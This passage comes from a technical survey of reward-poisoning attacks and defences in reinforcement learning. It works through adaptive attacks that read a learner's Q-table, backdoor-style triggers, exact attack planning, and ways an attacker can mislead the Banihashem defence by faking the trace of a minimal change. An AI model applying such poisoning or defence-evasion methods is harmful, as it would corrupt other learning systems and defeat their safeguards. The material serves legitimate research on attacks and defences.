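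The first check is also lenient. If the attacker halved its changes after the early phase and continued at that rate forever, the total would stay below the line but still grow in proportion to time. The second check measures behaviour directly, but some of its criteria are easy to meet. For example, the Half-Cheetah attack counts as a success if the robot's average speed is negative, however slowly it moves.

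Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also plot the distance between the learner's policy and the target policy, which shrinks in vulnerable versions and stays large in robust ones. They compute it from the weights of the two neural networks, which is a poor measure of behaviour because reordering the units within a layer changes the weights but not what the network does. Two policies can therefore act identically and still be far apart on the plot, so the behavioural results in the table are better evidence.

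The predictions apply to the learned features, not the task. Half-Cheetah supplied 100 vulnerable versions and 100 robust ones, so the task itself is neither vulnerable nor robust. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge in their theory section that there may be no guarantee for the original environment, but their conclusion says that the program accurately predicts attack success there. They also obtained the versions by stopping CTRL early and tuning its settings by hand until they had enough of each kind. If the robust versions tended to have poorer features, some learners may have failed to run backwards because they couldn't have learned it from any rewards. Training the same learners on unpoisoned rewards for running backwards would test this.

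In a separate experiment, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues generated artificial linear MDPs with 20 states and five actions, added noise to one component at a time, and recorded how often the sign of ε* changed. With the largest amount of noise in the reward weights, the sign stayed the same in at least 98% of clear cases, but in only 60% of cases with a margin between −0.1 and 0.1. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the sign. Noise in the features often did, even in small amounts. This matters for the control tasks, where CTRL has to estimate the features.

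## Attacks that react to the learner's internal state

The non-adaptive attack that is certain to work above the threshold Δ₃ can take a very long time. Zhang and colleagues studied how much sooner an attacker succeeds if it uses the learner's Q-table at every step to choose how to change the reward.

Their attacker tries to minimise the expected number of rounds on which the table is off target:

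minimise E[Σ 1(Q_t ∉ 𝒬†)], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here 𝒬† is the set of tables that give at least one target action a strictly higher value than every non-target action, in every state the attacker cares about. The attacker may ignore some states and accept any of several actions in others. The term 1(·) equals 1 when the table is outside 𝒬† and 0 otherwise.

A round counts as off target if the table is wrong in a state the learner has never visited, even if the learner has so far taken only the actions the attacker wanted.

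### One update at a time

An attacker who can see the table and knows the step size can calculate the reward that will flip the learner's preference in a single update. Suppose a Q-learner with a step size of 0.5 has learned the honest values in the two-state environment. It is in B, where staying is worth 2 and switching is worth 0.5, and it stays. Without interference, the entry for staying would remain at 2. The attacker wants to lower it to 0.4, which is below the value of switching by a margin η of 0.1. Because the step size is 0.5, only half of any change in the reward reaches the table, so the attacker has to deduct (2 − 0.4)/0.5 = 3.2. This lowers the reward from 1 to −2.2, and the new entry is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2.2 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.4.

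When the learner takes an action the attacker wants, the attacker instead adds just enough to put that action ahead of the others by η. If the learner doesn't happen to explore, the next updates are:

| Update | State and action | Entry without attack | Change to reward | Entry after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, stay | 2 | −3.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | B, switch | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | A, switch | 0.625 | −0.45 | 0.4 |

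After three updates, the table favours the target action in both states. (The formula that Zhang and colleagues print for unwanted actions adds η where it should subtract it. With their sign, the first update would leave staying at 0.6, still ahead of switching.)

By comparison, the benchmark penalty deducts 1.2 each time the learner stays in B, and the learner has to stay four times before switching looks better. An attacker who reads the table also needs four updates if its deductions are capped at 1.2, with the first three at the cap and the fourth slightly smaller. The adaptive attacker is therefore faster in this example only because it can make larger changes.

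This greedy rule can also require a large total change to the rewards. Staying in A gives a reward of 0, so its entry would fall from 0.5 towards 0 as the learner keeps staying there. To keep it 0.1 above the entry for switching, the attacker has to add 0.25 to the reward on every step, or about 2,500 over 10,000 steps. A further deduction of 1 at the third update would have put the entry for switching at −0.1, and the attacker could then have stopped changing rewards until the learner next tried that action. This alternative does not improve the objective, because both versions have three rounds off target.

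### Waiting for the learner to explore

The adaptive attacker has a larger advantage when the learner has to reach distant states. An attacker can change the table entry for a state only when the learner acts there, and the target policy may lead the learner away from that state.

The five-state chain from the feasibility experiments has this problem. The learner starts next to the goal, at the opposite end from the wall that the attacker wants it to walk into. Once it has adopted the target policy everywhere else, it keeps walking to the goal. It moves left only when it explores at random, which it does on 10% of steps, and half of those random moves go right, so it has a 5% chance of moving left on each step.

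From the starting state, the first move left takes 20 steps on average. Reaching the next state takes another 400, because the learner usually walks back to the goal and has to start again. The last move takes about 7,600 more, so the learner needs an average of 8,040 steps to reach the left-most state. Each additional state in the chain multiplies this average by about 19, so it is about 153,000 steps with six states and around seven trillion with twelve.

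An adaptive attacker can read the learner's table and still face this wait. If the attacker simply corrected the learner towards the target policy wherever the learner went, it would also teach the learner to walk right, and would then have to wait for the same unlikely series of random moves. This attack would never succeed if the learner never explored.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that non-adaptive attacks require exponential time, but their proof gives only an upper limit on the time one such attack takes. The calculation for the chain shows that a learner that already follows the target policy explores very slowly. It doesn't rule out a fixed attack that uses the learner's early training. For example, a learner whose table starts at zero prefers untried actions as long as the familiar ones have negative values, so a fixed penalty for reaching the goal could send it left before it has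 settled on going right.

A learner that needs 8,040 steps to reach the left-most state is behaving as the attacker wants almost everywhere else, apart from its random moves. Judged by the learner's actions, the attack may have succeeded long before the table is right. An attacker who plans to put the learner in a rare state later would still need the table to be right there. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a tutorial on such attacks, describes this kind of plan as a backdoor. For example, the attacker trains a vehicle to accelerate hard when it sees a particular sticker, then places the sticker in the scene after deployment.

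### The Fast Adaptive Attack

Zhang and colleagues avoid the wait by teaching the learner temporary policies that lead it to the states the attacker needs. Their Fast Adaptive Attack ranks the target states by distance from the start, farthest first, and then works on them one at a time.

For the first state on the list, the attacker computes a temporary policy that takes the shortest route to that state from every other state. It pushes the learner towards this policy with the one-step changes described above. In the chain, the temporary policy is to go left, so the attacker punishes moves to the right and rewards moves to the left where necessary. When the learner arrives, the attacker makes walking into the wall the learner's preferred action in that state.

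The attacker then turns to the next state on the list. The new temporary policy leads the learner to that state but keeps the target action in every state the attacker has already dealt with. If the learner explores in one of those states and gets a good result from a different action, the attacker lowers the reward enough to keep the target action ranked first. Once the learner prefers the target action in every target state, the attacker uses the target policy itself instead of a temporary one.

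The order matters because teaching the learner the target action in one state can keep it from reaching others. If the attacker first taught the learner to go right from the second state from the left, the learner could then reach the leftmost state only by exploring. Starting with the farthest state avoids this, since the shortest route to a nearer state doesn't pass through a farther one.

The number of visits the attack needs in each state depends on the number of actions. When the learner takes an unwanted action, the attacker lowers that action's estimated value below the target action's, but another unwanted action may still have the highest value. Without exploration, a state with |A| actions therefore needs at most |A| − 1 visits. If the learner explores with probability p, the state needs at most |A|/(1 − p) visits on average.

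### What the bound requires

For an environment with |S| states, episodes of at most H steps and k target states, Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected number of rounds off target is at most

k · |S| · |A| · H/(1 − p) + |A|/(1 − p) · (|A|/p)^k · D.

D is the longest expected travel time between any two states for a learner that takes the best route but still explores with probability p.

The first term accounts for the episodes in which the learner is still learning the temporary policies, and the second for travel to the target states. Each finished target state may send the learner the wrong way, and the learner may then get past it only by choosing the one useful action at random. The probability of this is at least p/|A|, so each target state can multiply the travel time by |A|/p. With two actions and 10% exploration, that factor is 20.

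The bound is therefore exponential in k, the number of target states. It is polynomial in the size of the environment only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of |S| and H and D are polynomial, as they are in grid worlds with reasonably short episodes. The bound guarantees a fast attack when the attacker wants to change the learner's behaviour in a few states of a large environment.

The cap must also be large enough to allow every change the method requires, and Zhang and colleagues call such a cap Δ₄. They have no formula for it, but found by simulation that it is 1 in the five-state chain, about eight times Δ₃.

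Δ₄ depends heavily on the step size, because a smaller step size gives each new reward less weight, so it takes a more extreme reward to change the learner's preferred action in one update. The first deduction in the two-state example was 3.2 with a step size of 0.5. It would be about 1.8 with the step size of 0.9 used in the experiments, and 16 with a step size of 0.1. Learners often reduce their step size during training, so an attacker who starts late may need a much higher cap than one who is present from the start.

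### The learner as the attacker's environment

The Fast Adaptive Attack is a hand-written strategy, and there may be faster ones. Zhang and colleagues search for them by treating the attack as a decision process. Its state consists of the learner's current state and action, the next state, the original reward and the whole Q-table. The attacker's action is a number between −Δ and Δ, which it adds to the reward. The learner then updates the Q-table and chooses its next action, and the environment responds. This produces the attacker's next state. Ma describes the same idea in terms of control theory, where the learner's policy is the state of a system and the rewards are the signals that steer it.

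An attacker who knows the environment and the learner's settings can simulate this process and use reinforcement learning to find a good strategy. But the original objective is hard to learn from, because it stays at 1 in every round until the table is right in all target states. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a loss that measures how far the table still has to move:

loss = Σ max(0, best non-target value − best target value + η), summed over the target states.

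In the two-state example, this loss starts at 2.2 and falls to 0.6 after the first update, when the learner begins to prefer leaving B. The loss is still 0.6 after the second update and reaches 0 after the third. The original objective would give the attacker no sign of progress until the end.

The table contains one number for every state and action, so an exact solution is feasible only in the smallest environments. Zhang and colleagues used Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3), a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. They trained each attack for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, so an attack that succeeds within a few dozen steps may have taken five million steps of training.

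The same approach applies to learners without a Q-table, as long as the attacker can describe their internal state. Zhang and colleagues attacked a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network, after it had learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. The full internal state would include all the network's weights and its stored experience, so they froze every layer except the last. They also changed the attacker's goal to making the network perform as badly as possible. The attack that TD3 found ruined the network's performance much faster than a constant deduction of 1.1, which turned the usual reward of 1 into −0.1.

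Later work uses the word "adaptive" for attackers with less access. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies agents that adjust to a new task using a record of recent steps. It calls an attacker adaptive if the attacker's changes to the rewards depend on the agent's past interactions, whether or not the attacker can see the agent's internal values. Seeing those values can make little difference against a Q-learner, because an attacker who knows the initial Q-table and the settings, and has seen every step and every poisoned reward, can calculate the current table.

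### Larger changes or better information

The best-known comparison from Zhang and colleagues uses the five-state chain, with a learner whose table starts at zero. The figures are averages over 1,000 runs of 100,000 rounds:

| Attack | Cap on each change | Rounds off target |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack behind Δ₃ | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack | 1 | 30.4 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack refined by TD3 | 1 | 13 |

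Zhang and colleagues cite the first two figures as confirmation that adaptive attacks are fundamentally more efficient. But the adaptive attacker could also make changes five times as large, so the table alone doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from reading the learner's values.

The experiments also compared fixed and adaptive attacks at the same caps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. TD3 was used to search for the best fixed attack, meaning one that ignores the Q-table. A higher cap helped the fixed attacks only slightly, and the learner still spent many rounds off target. That fits the waiting time of 8,040 steps, which a larger change can't shorten once the learner has settled into walking right. At a cap of 1, the adaptive attacks were far faster than the fixed ones, so larger changes don't explain the whole gap.

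At a cap of 0.1, however, the adaptive attacks were no better than the fixed ones. A change of 0.1 only cancels the penalty for a single move, which is small compared with the reward of 1 at the goal. The attacker can see that the learner needs to go left but can do little to steer it there. Reading the table therefore helps a great deal when the cap is high enough for the attacker to redirect the learner at will, but gives no benefit when the attacker can barely influence where the learner goes.

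Even the Fast Adaptive Attack probably spends most of its 30 rounds waiting for the learner to leave the left-most state. Once the learner prefers to walk into the wall there, it leaves only by a random move to the right, which takes 20 steps on average unless the episode ends first. The attacker also has to correct the learner's behavior in the other states. The refined attack averages 13 rounds, which suggests that TD3 found a way to avoid much of this delay.

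Another experiment used chains of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states, with a cap of 2 for every attack. The number of rounds needed by the best fixed attack that TD3 found grew roughly exponentially with the number of states, while the number needed by both versions of the Fast Adaptive Attack grew linearly. Because the caps were equal, this is better evidence that adapting to the learner helps than the comparison of 9,430 with 30.4. It doesn't prove that every fixed attack is slow, since TD3 may have missed better ones. Zhang and colleagues also usually counted only the first 100,000 rounds, so growth by a factor of 19 per state would soon exceed what they could measure.

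The adaptive results are also much better than the theory predicts. Every state except the goal is a target state in these chains, so k grows with the length of the chain and the polynomial guarantee doesn't apply. For five states, the second term of the bound alone is more than a million rounds. Zhang and colleagues present the straight-line growth as a check on their theorem, but it is an encouraging result for the attacker, and nobody has explained it.

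### Where TD3 fails on its own

TD3 was useful only when it started from a good strategy. In separate tests, Zhang and colleagues compared three adaptive attacks: the hand-written one, TD3 trained from scratch, and TD3 trained to add a correction to the hand-written one. They used chains of 6 and 12 states and a 10 × 10 grid with two target policies, and ran each attack 20 times.

TD3 trained from scratch did not achieve all the target actions in any of the four tests. It succeeded only in states that the learner visited often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker also had an exploration problem. TD3 tries new strategies by adding random noise to its changes to the reward, and this noise rarely leads a learner to a few distant states.

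The hand-written attack reached every target state. Refining it made little difference for the first target policy in the grid, where the state farthest from the start is also the beginning of a path of target actions. A learner that starts there and takes the target actions passes through the remaining target states on its own. Under the second target policy, the farthest state is in the middle of the path, so starting there is less efficient. The hand-written attack took about 1,000 steps, and the refined version took about 500.

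Ranking states by distance is thus a safe rule, but not always the best one. The results also show only how fast the best known strategy was in each of these environments. The optimal adaptive attack remains unidentified in all of them, and a better search might find a faster strategy.

*Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* points out that an adaptive attack may also be easier to detect, because its rewards change over time while those in a fixed attack are consistent. In the two-state example, the reward for staying in B is 1 until the attacker arrives and then drops to −2.2. A defender who compared rewards for the same action would notice this drop, but would see nothing unusual in a fixed attack that had been running from the beginning.

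### Exact solutions for a victim that doesn't learn

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, also turn the attacker's problem into a decision process, and they can solve theirs exactly. At each step, their attacker can change the environment's state, what the victim observes, the action the victim takes and the reward the victim receives. Each kind of change is restricted to an allowed set, which represents physical limits or the risk of detection.

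The attacker has its own reward function, which might be the negative of the victim's reward, for example, or 1 each time the victim takes the target action. McMahan and colleagues split every step into four smaller ones, so that the attacker makes one decision at a time. They also replace the discount factor γ with its fourth root, which leaves the discounting per full step unchanged. The result is an ordinary MDP whose optimal policy is the best possible attack. If the environment has a finite number of possible rewards, standard planning methods find this policy in polynomial time. An attacker who doesn't know the environment or the victim's policy can learn the attack by interacting with them.

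This is a stronger result than the TD3 experiments provide, but the victim follows a fixed policy and isn't learning, so poisoned rewards don't affect what it does. In the two-state environment, a victim whose policy is to stay in B would stay there whether it received 1 or −100. An attacker who could change only the rewards could minimize them by sending the lowest one allowed at every step, but couldn't make the victim go to A.

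The experiments therefore use the other three kinds of attack. The victim has to cross a 10 × 10 grid with patches of lava in 20 steps, and the attacker can interfere only in two corners. Without an attack, the victim's policy earns a reward of 3. The best attack on its observations reduces the reward to −100, and the best attack on its actions reduces it to −160. Moving the victim directly only reduces the reward to 0, because the victim immediately walks out of the lava.

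McMahan and colleagues note that their construction also covers victims with a finite memory, if the attacker includes the contents of that memory in its own state. Formally, this could describe a learner for a limited number of steps, since its next action depends on what has happened so far. But the guarantee is polynomial in the size of a complete list of the victim's possible histories and its response to each. In the two-state environment, with only two possible rewards, 20 steps allow more than a trillion sequences of actions and rewards. A Q-table summarises these histories compactly, but its entries can take so many values that exact planning soon becomes impractical.

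McMahan and colleagues observe that none of the earlier training-time attacks is optimal, and their own method doesn't provide a practical way to compute an optimal attack on a Q-learner. The closest exact results come from research on teaching. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2020) derives the minimum number of steps a teacher needs to guide a Q-learner using rewards, for teachers with different degrees of control over the environment, and gives teaching methods that achieve this minimum.

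## A learner that expects the optimal attack

All the attacks described so far assume a learner that trusts its rewards. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) studies a learner that suspects an attack and knows how the attacker would have planned it. Unlike the thresholds of Zhang and colleagues, its defence doesn't depend on a limit on how much the attacker can change the rewards.

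The learner plans from stored rewards. It knows the transitions but sees only the poisoned rewards. It also knows that the attacker solved the stored-rewards problem with p = 2, making the smallest change in Euclidean distance that achieves a margin of ε. The learner can easily identify the target policy, because that policy is the best one under the poisoned rewards. It is harder to work out what the true rewards could have been.

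### The trace of a minimal change

In the two-state environment with ε = 0.1, the smallest Euclidean change adds 0.4 to the reward for each target action and deducts 0.8 from the reward for staying in B. Its size is √(0.4² + 0.4² + 0.8²), or about 0.98. The poisoned scores are:

| In A | In B | Poisoned score | Behind the target policy by |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | switch (target policy) | 0.4 | – |
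| stay | stay | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| switch | switch | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| switch | stay (original best policy) | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Of the two neighbour constraints, only the one for the policy that stays in both states is tight. The attacker had to make that policy worse, and stopped once it trailed the target policy by exactly the margin. The policy that switches in both states trails by more than the margin, so the attacker can't have changed any rewards to suppress it. Otherwise, a slightly smaller change would also have succeeded.

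The trace also shows which rewards the attacker changed, and in what proportions. Let ψ^π(s, a) be the visit weight that policy π gives action a in state s. A neighbour's lead over the target policy is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights ψ^neighbour − ψ^π†. The smallest Euclidean change that lowers this sum by a given amount changes each reward in proportion to its weight. For the neighbour that stays in both states, the weights are −0.25 for each target action, 0.5 for staying in B and 0 for switching in A. The attack changes each reward by −1.6 times its weight.

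In general, the true rewards must have the form

R = R̂ + Σ α(s, a) · (ψ^neighbour − ψ^π†), with every α(s, a) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the neighbours that trail by exactly ε. Banihashem and colleagues also prove the converse, that every reward function of this form would have led the attacker to the same poisoned rewards. The learner therefore knows the directions of the possible changes but not their sizes. In the example, α = 1.6 gives the true rewards, but α = 0 is also possible, in which case nobody has changed anything.

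### Planning for the worst case

The learner looks for the policy whose lowest possible true score is highest. For any policy π,

true score = poisoned score + Σ α(s, a) · Γ(π),

where Γ(π) is the sum of (ψ^neighbour − ψ^π†) · ψ^π over all states and actions, calculated separately for each tight neighbour. Γ is positive if π relies more on rewards the attacker would have lowered than on rewards it would have raised.

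Since α has no upper limit, a single negative Γ means that the true score could be arbitrarily low. If no Γ is negative, the worst case is α = 0, and the true score is at least the poisoned one. The best defence is therefore the policy with the highest poisoned score among those with no negative Γ. The learner can find it with a linear program over visit weights:

maximise Σ ψ(s, a) · R̂(s, a),

subject to

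Σ (ψ^neighbour − ψ^π†) · ψ ≥ 0 for every tight neighbour,

Σ ψ(s, a) over a = (1 − γ) · σ(s) + γ · Σ P(s̃, ã, s) · ψ(s̃, ã) for every state s,

ψ(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here σ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The last two lines allow only visit weights that some policy can produce. The resulting policy takes action a in state s with probability ψ(s, a) divided by the total weight of s.

In the example, the first constraint requires the weight on staying in B to be at least half the combined weight on the two target actions. The solution is to always stay in A, and to stay in B with probability 0.8 and leave it with probability 0.2.

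| Policy | Poisoned score | Lowest possible true score | Actual true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target policy | 0.4 | no lower limit | 0 |
| Switch in both states | 0.2 | no lower limit | 0 |
| Stay in both states | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Original best policy | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Defence | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The defence has the best guarantee, but two other policies actually do better. The learner can't rule out that the rewards have not been poisoned, in which case the original best policy would score only 0.15.

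An example from Banihashem and colleagues, a bandit with seven arms, shows why mixing actions helps. The best two arms have rewards of 10 and 9, and the target arm has a reward of 3. With a margin of 1, the attacker raises the target arm's reward to 8 and lowers the other two to 7. The three rewards add up to 22 both before and after the attack, so a learner that pulls each of these arms a third of the time gets an average reward of 22/3, or about 7.3, under either set of rewards. Without the defence, it would always pull the target arm and get a true reward of 3.

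The guarantee doesn't cover how the defence compares with following the target policy. In an earlier version of the paper, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) bound the loss relative to the true best policy. The bound requires the defence's Γ to be at least as high as the target policy's for every tight neighbour. The two-state environment meets this condition. The bound there is 0.477, and the actual loss is 0.417, compared with 0.75 for an undefended learner. They also prove that when the condition fails, the defence can be arbitrarily worse than the target policy under some true rewards consistent with the trace.

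### If the attacker measures cost differently

The defence works because the learner knows what the attacker was minimising. If the learner knows only that the attacker used some p-norm with finite p, it can still get a guarantee by avoiding every target action. Such an attacker never raises a non-target reward, since that would make the total change larger and the attack harder. In the two-state environment, avoiding the target actions means following the original best policy, which has a guaranteed score of 0.15. Finding the best guarantee in this case is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. If the learner knows that p = 1, the problem is convex again.

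An attack that minimises the largest single change to the rewards can leave no usable evidence of their true values, because once it has to change one reward by x, it can change all the others by up to x without increasing that maximum. Banihashem and colleagues give an example with four arms that appear to pay 1, 0, 0 and 0, where the margin is 1. The true rewards could be 1 − x, x, −x and −x for any large x, and the arm that pays x could be any of the last three. To avoid arbitrarily large losses in every case, a policy would have to pull each of those three arms at least half the time, which is impossible.

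The benchmark penalty Δ* is also hard to defend against in this way, but for a different reason. It only lowers rewards for non-target actions, so a learner that expects it can infer that the target policy's score is unaltered and that every other policy's true score is at least its poisoned one. In the worst case, the observed rewards are the true ones, and the target policy has the best guarantee. In the two-state environment, the learner would follow the target policy and score 0. A learner that wrongly expected the Euclidean attack would find both neighbours tight, choose its actions uniformly at random, and score 0.25.

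### When the learner doesn't know the margin

If the attacker changed anything, at least one neighbour trails the target policy by exactly ε and none trails by less. The learner can therefore calculate the margin ε from the poisoned rewards, as the target policy's smallest lead over a neighbour. It can't tell whether an attack took place, though, because unpoisoned rewards also have a smallest lead.

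Banihashem and colleagues let the learner choose an upper bound ε_D on the attacker's margin. If the smallest lead is at most ε_D, the learner treats it as a sign of an attack and uses the defence. Otherwise it optimises the rewards as given, so an attacker whose margin exceeds ε_D gets the learner to adopt the target policy in full.

A high ε_D can lower the learner's score when there is no attack. With honest rewards in the two-state environment, the best policy scores 0.25 higher than its closest neighbour. A learner with ε_D = 0.3 would mistake this gap for a trace of an attack and switch out of A only 20% of the time instead of always. Its score would fall from 0.75 to 0.583.

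### Experiments with the defence

Banihashem and colleagues first tested the defence on the four-state chain that Rakhsha and colleagues had used, with γ = 0.99, a margin of 0.1 and ε_D = 0.2. Under the true rewards, the best policy scored 0.34, the target policy −0.42 and the defence 0.03. The defence therefore recovered about 59% of the loss the attack would have caused. Its score under the poisoned rewards was also 0.03, so the guarantee was exact to two decimal places.

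The next experiments used the navigation task from the same work and a grid with 18 states, and varied both the margin and ε_D from 0.1 to 0.9. The target policy scored −0.26 in the navigation task and −1.75 in the grid, while the best policy scored 0.45 and −0.70. In both environments, the defence scored well above the target policy whenever ε_D was at least as large as the margin. For a chain of four states, computing the attack took 0.01 seconds and computing the defence took 0.05 seconds. For a chain of 100 states, the times were 0.13 and 1.83 seconds.

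The trace consists of exact ties, so they also tested the defence with random noise in the rewards, averaging over 100 runs. The defence still beat the target policy, but noise added after the attack did more harm than noise added before it. Noise before the attack only changes the rewards the attacker starts from, while noise afterwards breaks the ties, so the learner misses some of the suppressed neighbours. Counting a neighbour as tight if its gap was within 0.1 of the margin, instead of 0.0001, helped with noisy rewards. Without noise, it could lower the score because the learner then included neighbours that the attacker hadn't suppressed.

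### An attacker who anticipates the defence

An attacker who knows ε_D can choose a margin larger than it, and Banihashem and colleagues prove that the learner then adopts the target policy. In the two-state environment with ε_D = 0.2, a margin of 0.21 is enough, and it increases the size of the attack from 0.98 to 1.16, or by 18%. They point out that a larger margin requires a larger attack, and leave to future work how the attacker and the learner should choose their parameters.

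A learner with no upper limit on ε_D would avoid this problem, but it would treat all honest rewards as suspicious. An attacker can also mislead the learner about how it changed the rewards. Suppose it starts from the smallest Euclidean change, then adds 0.2 to the reward for switching in A and deducts another 0.02 from the reward for staying in B. The policy that switches in both states now trails by exactly 0.1, and the policy that stays in both trails by 0.11. The learner concludes that the attacker suppressed switching in A, so it defends by switching out of A about 47% of the time and always leaving B. This defence has a true score of 0, below the guaranteed minimum of 0.343.

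This attack has a size of 1.016, less than 4% above the minimum. It doesn't produce the exact target policy, but it removes all the benefit of the defence. A learner with a tolerance of 0.1 would catch this version, because it would count both neighbours as tight and score 0.25, but a cleverer attacker could move the gaps further apart with a larger attack. The guarantee of Banihashem and colleagues covers none of these attacks, because it assumes that the attacker made the smallest possible change.

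### Choosing a defence over many rounds

Park, Fazel and Dvijotham point out in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that research on provable defences against data poisoning has mostly assumed an attacker who changes the data before training begins. Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) study an attacker who adapts to the defence over T rounds in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*. Each round has a new reward function but the same transitions. The attacker chooses an attack parameter, such as the margin, while the learner chooses a defence parameter from a list of D options. The learner then computes a policy from the poisoned rewards and finds out the policy's true score.

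The attacker sees the true rewards before poisoning them and can change them by any amount. After each round, it sees the learner's policy, the parameter the learner chose and the probabilities the learner used to make that choice. The attacker uses a no-regret algorithm to improve its own choices. The learner's regret is its shortfall against the best single defence parameter in hindsight, so a learner can have low regret and still score badly if every available parameter works badly.

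If the sequence of true rewards can be arbitrary, the learner can use Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm that treats each parameter as an arm and gives more weight to arms that have scored well. Its regret is at most of order √(T · D · ln D). Nika and colleagues show that, in general, no learner's regret can grow more slowly than √T, even if the learner sees the true rewards and the attacker's probabilities after every round.

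With that extra information, the learner can do better if the true rewards come independently from a fixed distribution. Nika and colleagues propose an algorithm that averages past results for each pair of attack and defence parameters and expects the attacker's strategy to change gradually. Ignoring logarithmic factors in the last two cases, they give these bounds:

| Attacker | Growth of the learner's regret |
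|---|---|
| Always uses the same parameter | log T |
| Uses Hedge, a standard no-regret algorithm | T^(1/4) |
| Uses one of a broader class of no-regret algorithms | T^(1/3) |

The proofs for the last two rows set the attacker's learning rate as well as the learner's, although a real attacker would choose its own.

The experiments used the Euclidean attack and 20 possible parameters, from 0 to 0.95. In the navigation task with arbitrary rewards, regret grew linearly over 10,000 rounds for an undefended learner and for one that always set the parameter to 0.5, but more slowly for one that chose the parameter with Exp3. A learner that ignored the poisoned rewards and ran Exp3 directly on the task's 512 policies began to improve only very late. In the grid, it would have had to choose among about 69 billion. With random rewards and the extra information, the new algorithm converged in under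 100 rounds.

These experiments may make the learner's problem harder than necessary. Against the Euclidean attack, the learner can determine the margin from the poisoned rewards, so it only has to learn when to treat rewards as poisoned. The general framework also covers attacks whose parameter can't be determined from the poisoned rewards.

Nika and colleagues also show that a learner needs to know the attacker's method. In their example, the true rewards for three actions are either 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 or 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, with equal probability. The attacker uses a different method in each case, so that the learner always sees 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. A learner that knows which method the attacker used can recover the true rewards and earn 0.7 every round. One that doesn't know can do no better than always choose the first action, which earns 0.6 on average, so its regret grows by 0.1 per round.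 (The paper gives 0.55 per round, but that is what a learner earns by choosing at random between the first and third actions.)

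## Why full-knowledge attacks serve as the benchmark

Many people who might tamper with rewards know less than the attackers described so far. Researchers who design attacks for them often report how close the result comes to an attack with full knowledge. In the U2 paper, for example, Rakhsha and colleagues claim a "near-matching performance" for their black-box attack, and the white-box attack they compare it with is the benchmark penalty Δ*. The reasoning behind this kind of comparison is roughly as follows:

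1. An attacker who knows more can copy one who knows less, so the lowest possible white-box cost is never higher than the lowest possible black-box cost.
2. The benchmark is the best white-box attack.
3. The comparison scores both attacks by the same cost, against the same learner.

The difference in attack cost between a black-box attack and the white-box benchmark shows how much not knowing the environment adds to the attacker's cost. If the benchmark has a cost of 360 and a black-box attack on the same learner has a cost of 500, the added cost is 140.

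Δ* is also a practical benchmark because a black-box attacker can approximate it. Its formula contains only V†, Q† and visit weights, which all follow from the environment's rewards and transitions. An attacker who sees the learner's states, actions and rewards can estimate the rewards by averaging and the transitions by counting. Suppose the attacker in the two-state environment knows everything except the reward for staying in B, which it has narrowed down to between 0.9 and 1.1. Deducting 1.3 instead of 1.2 is then certain to be enough. A benchmark built on the learner's Q-table would be much harder to approximate, because an attacker who doesn't know the algorithm can't tell whether the learner has one.

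### Copying a less informed attacker

A white-box attacker can ignore its extra knowledge and do exactly what a black-box attacker would do. In any given environment, it can therefore achieve the same result without changing the rewards any more than the black-box attacker does, even if the black-box attacker was lucky. But this holds only for the best possible attacks at each level of knowledge. A published attack may still do worse than a less-informed one if it uses its knowledge poorly.

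Comparing a black-box attack with a white-box one measures the value of knowledge only if both attackers have the same powers. In the stay-or-switch example from *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, even a fully informed attacker fails if it can change only the rewards for switching and must keep them between 0 and 1. An attacker that knows nothing about the environment can succeed if it can also replace the learner's actions. Whenever the learner tries to switch, the attacker makes it stay and reports a reward of 0. Staying then earns more than trying to switch, and both lead to the same state.

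The same problem arises if the benchmark is restricted in ways that the black-box attack isn't. Δ* never changes target rewards or varies over time, while U2 changes target rewards and varies over time as it gathers data. The black-box attack of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also changes target rewards, first to steer the learner and later to compensate for that steering. A white-box attacker limited to fixed penalties on non-target actions can't copy either attack.

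Finally, the benchmark attacker has to know everything the other attacker knows. Sun and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the learner but not the environment, while the attacker who computes Δ* knows the environment but not the learner. Neither knows enough to copy the other's attack, so there is no reason to expect either to have the lower cost.

### What Δ* minimises

Rakhsha and colleagues call Δ* the "optimal white-box attack". It minimises the largest deduction for a given margin ε, among fixed attacks that leave rewards for target actions unchanged. The total deduction also depends on how often the learner deviates from the target policy. A small ε keeps each deduction small, but it makes the target policy harder to distinguish from neighbouring policies, so the learner may take longer to settle on it.

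In the two-state environment, the largest penalty is 1 + 2ε. If each off-target step adds a cost of λ = 1, a deviation costs at most 2 + 2ε. Suppose the number of deviations is proportional to ((2ε + 1)/ε)². This is an assumption made to illustrate the trade-off, not a proven result. It follows a common pattern in statistics, where the number of samples needed to detect a difference grows with the square of the data's range divided by that difference. The largest penalty stands in for the range here. If the learner deviates 300 times with a margin of 0.1, the bound on the total cost changes with the margin as follows:

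| Margin ε | Largest penalty | Assumed deviations | Bound on total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 300 | 660 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33 | 100 |
| 1.28 | 3.56 | 16 | 73 |
| 5 | 11 | 10 | 121 |

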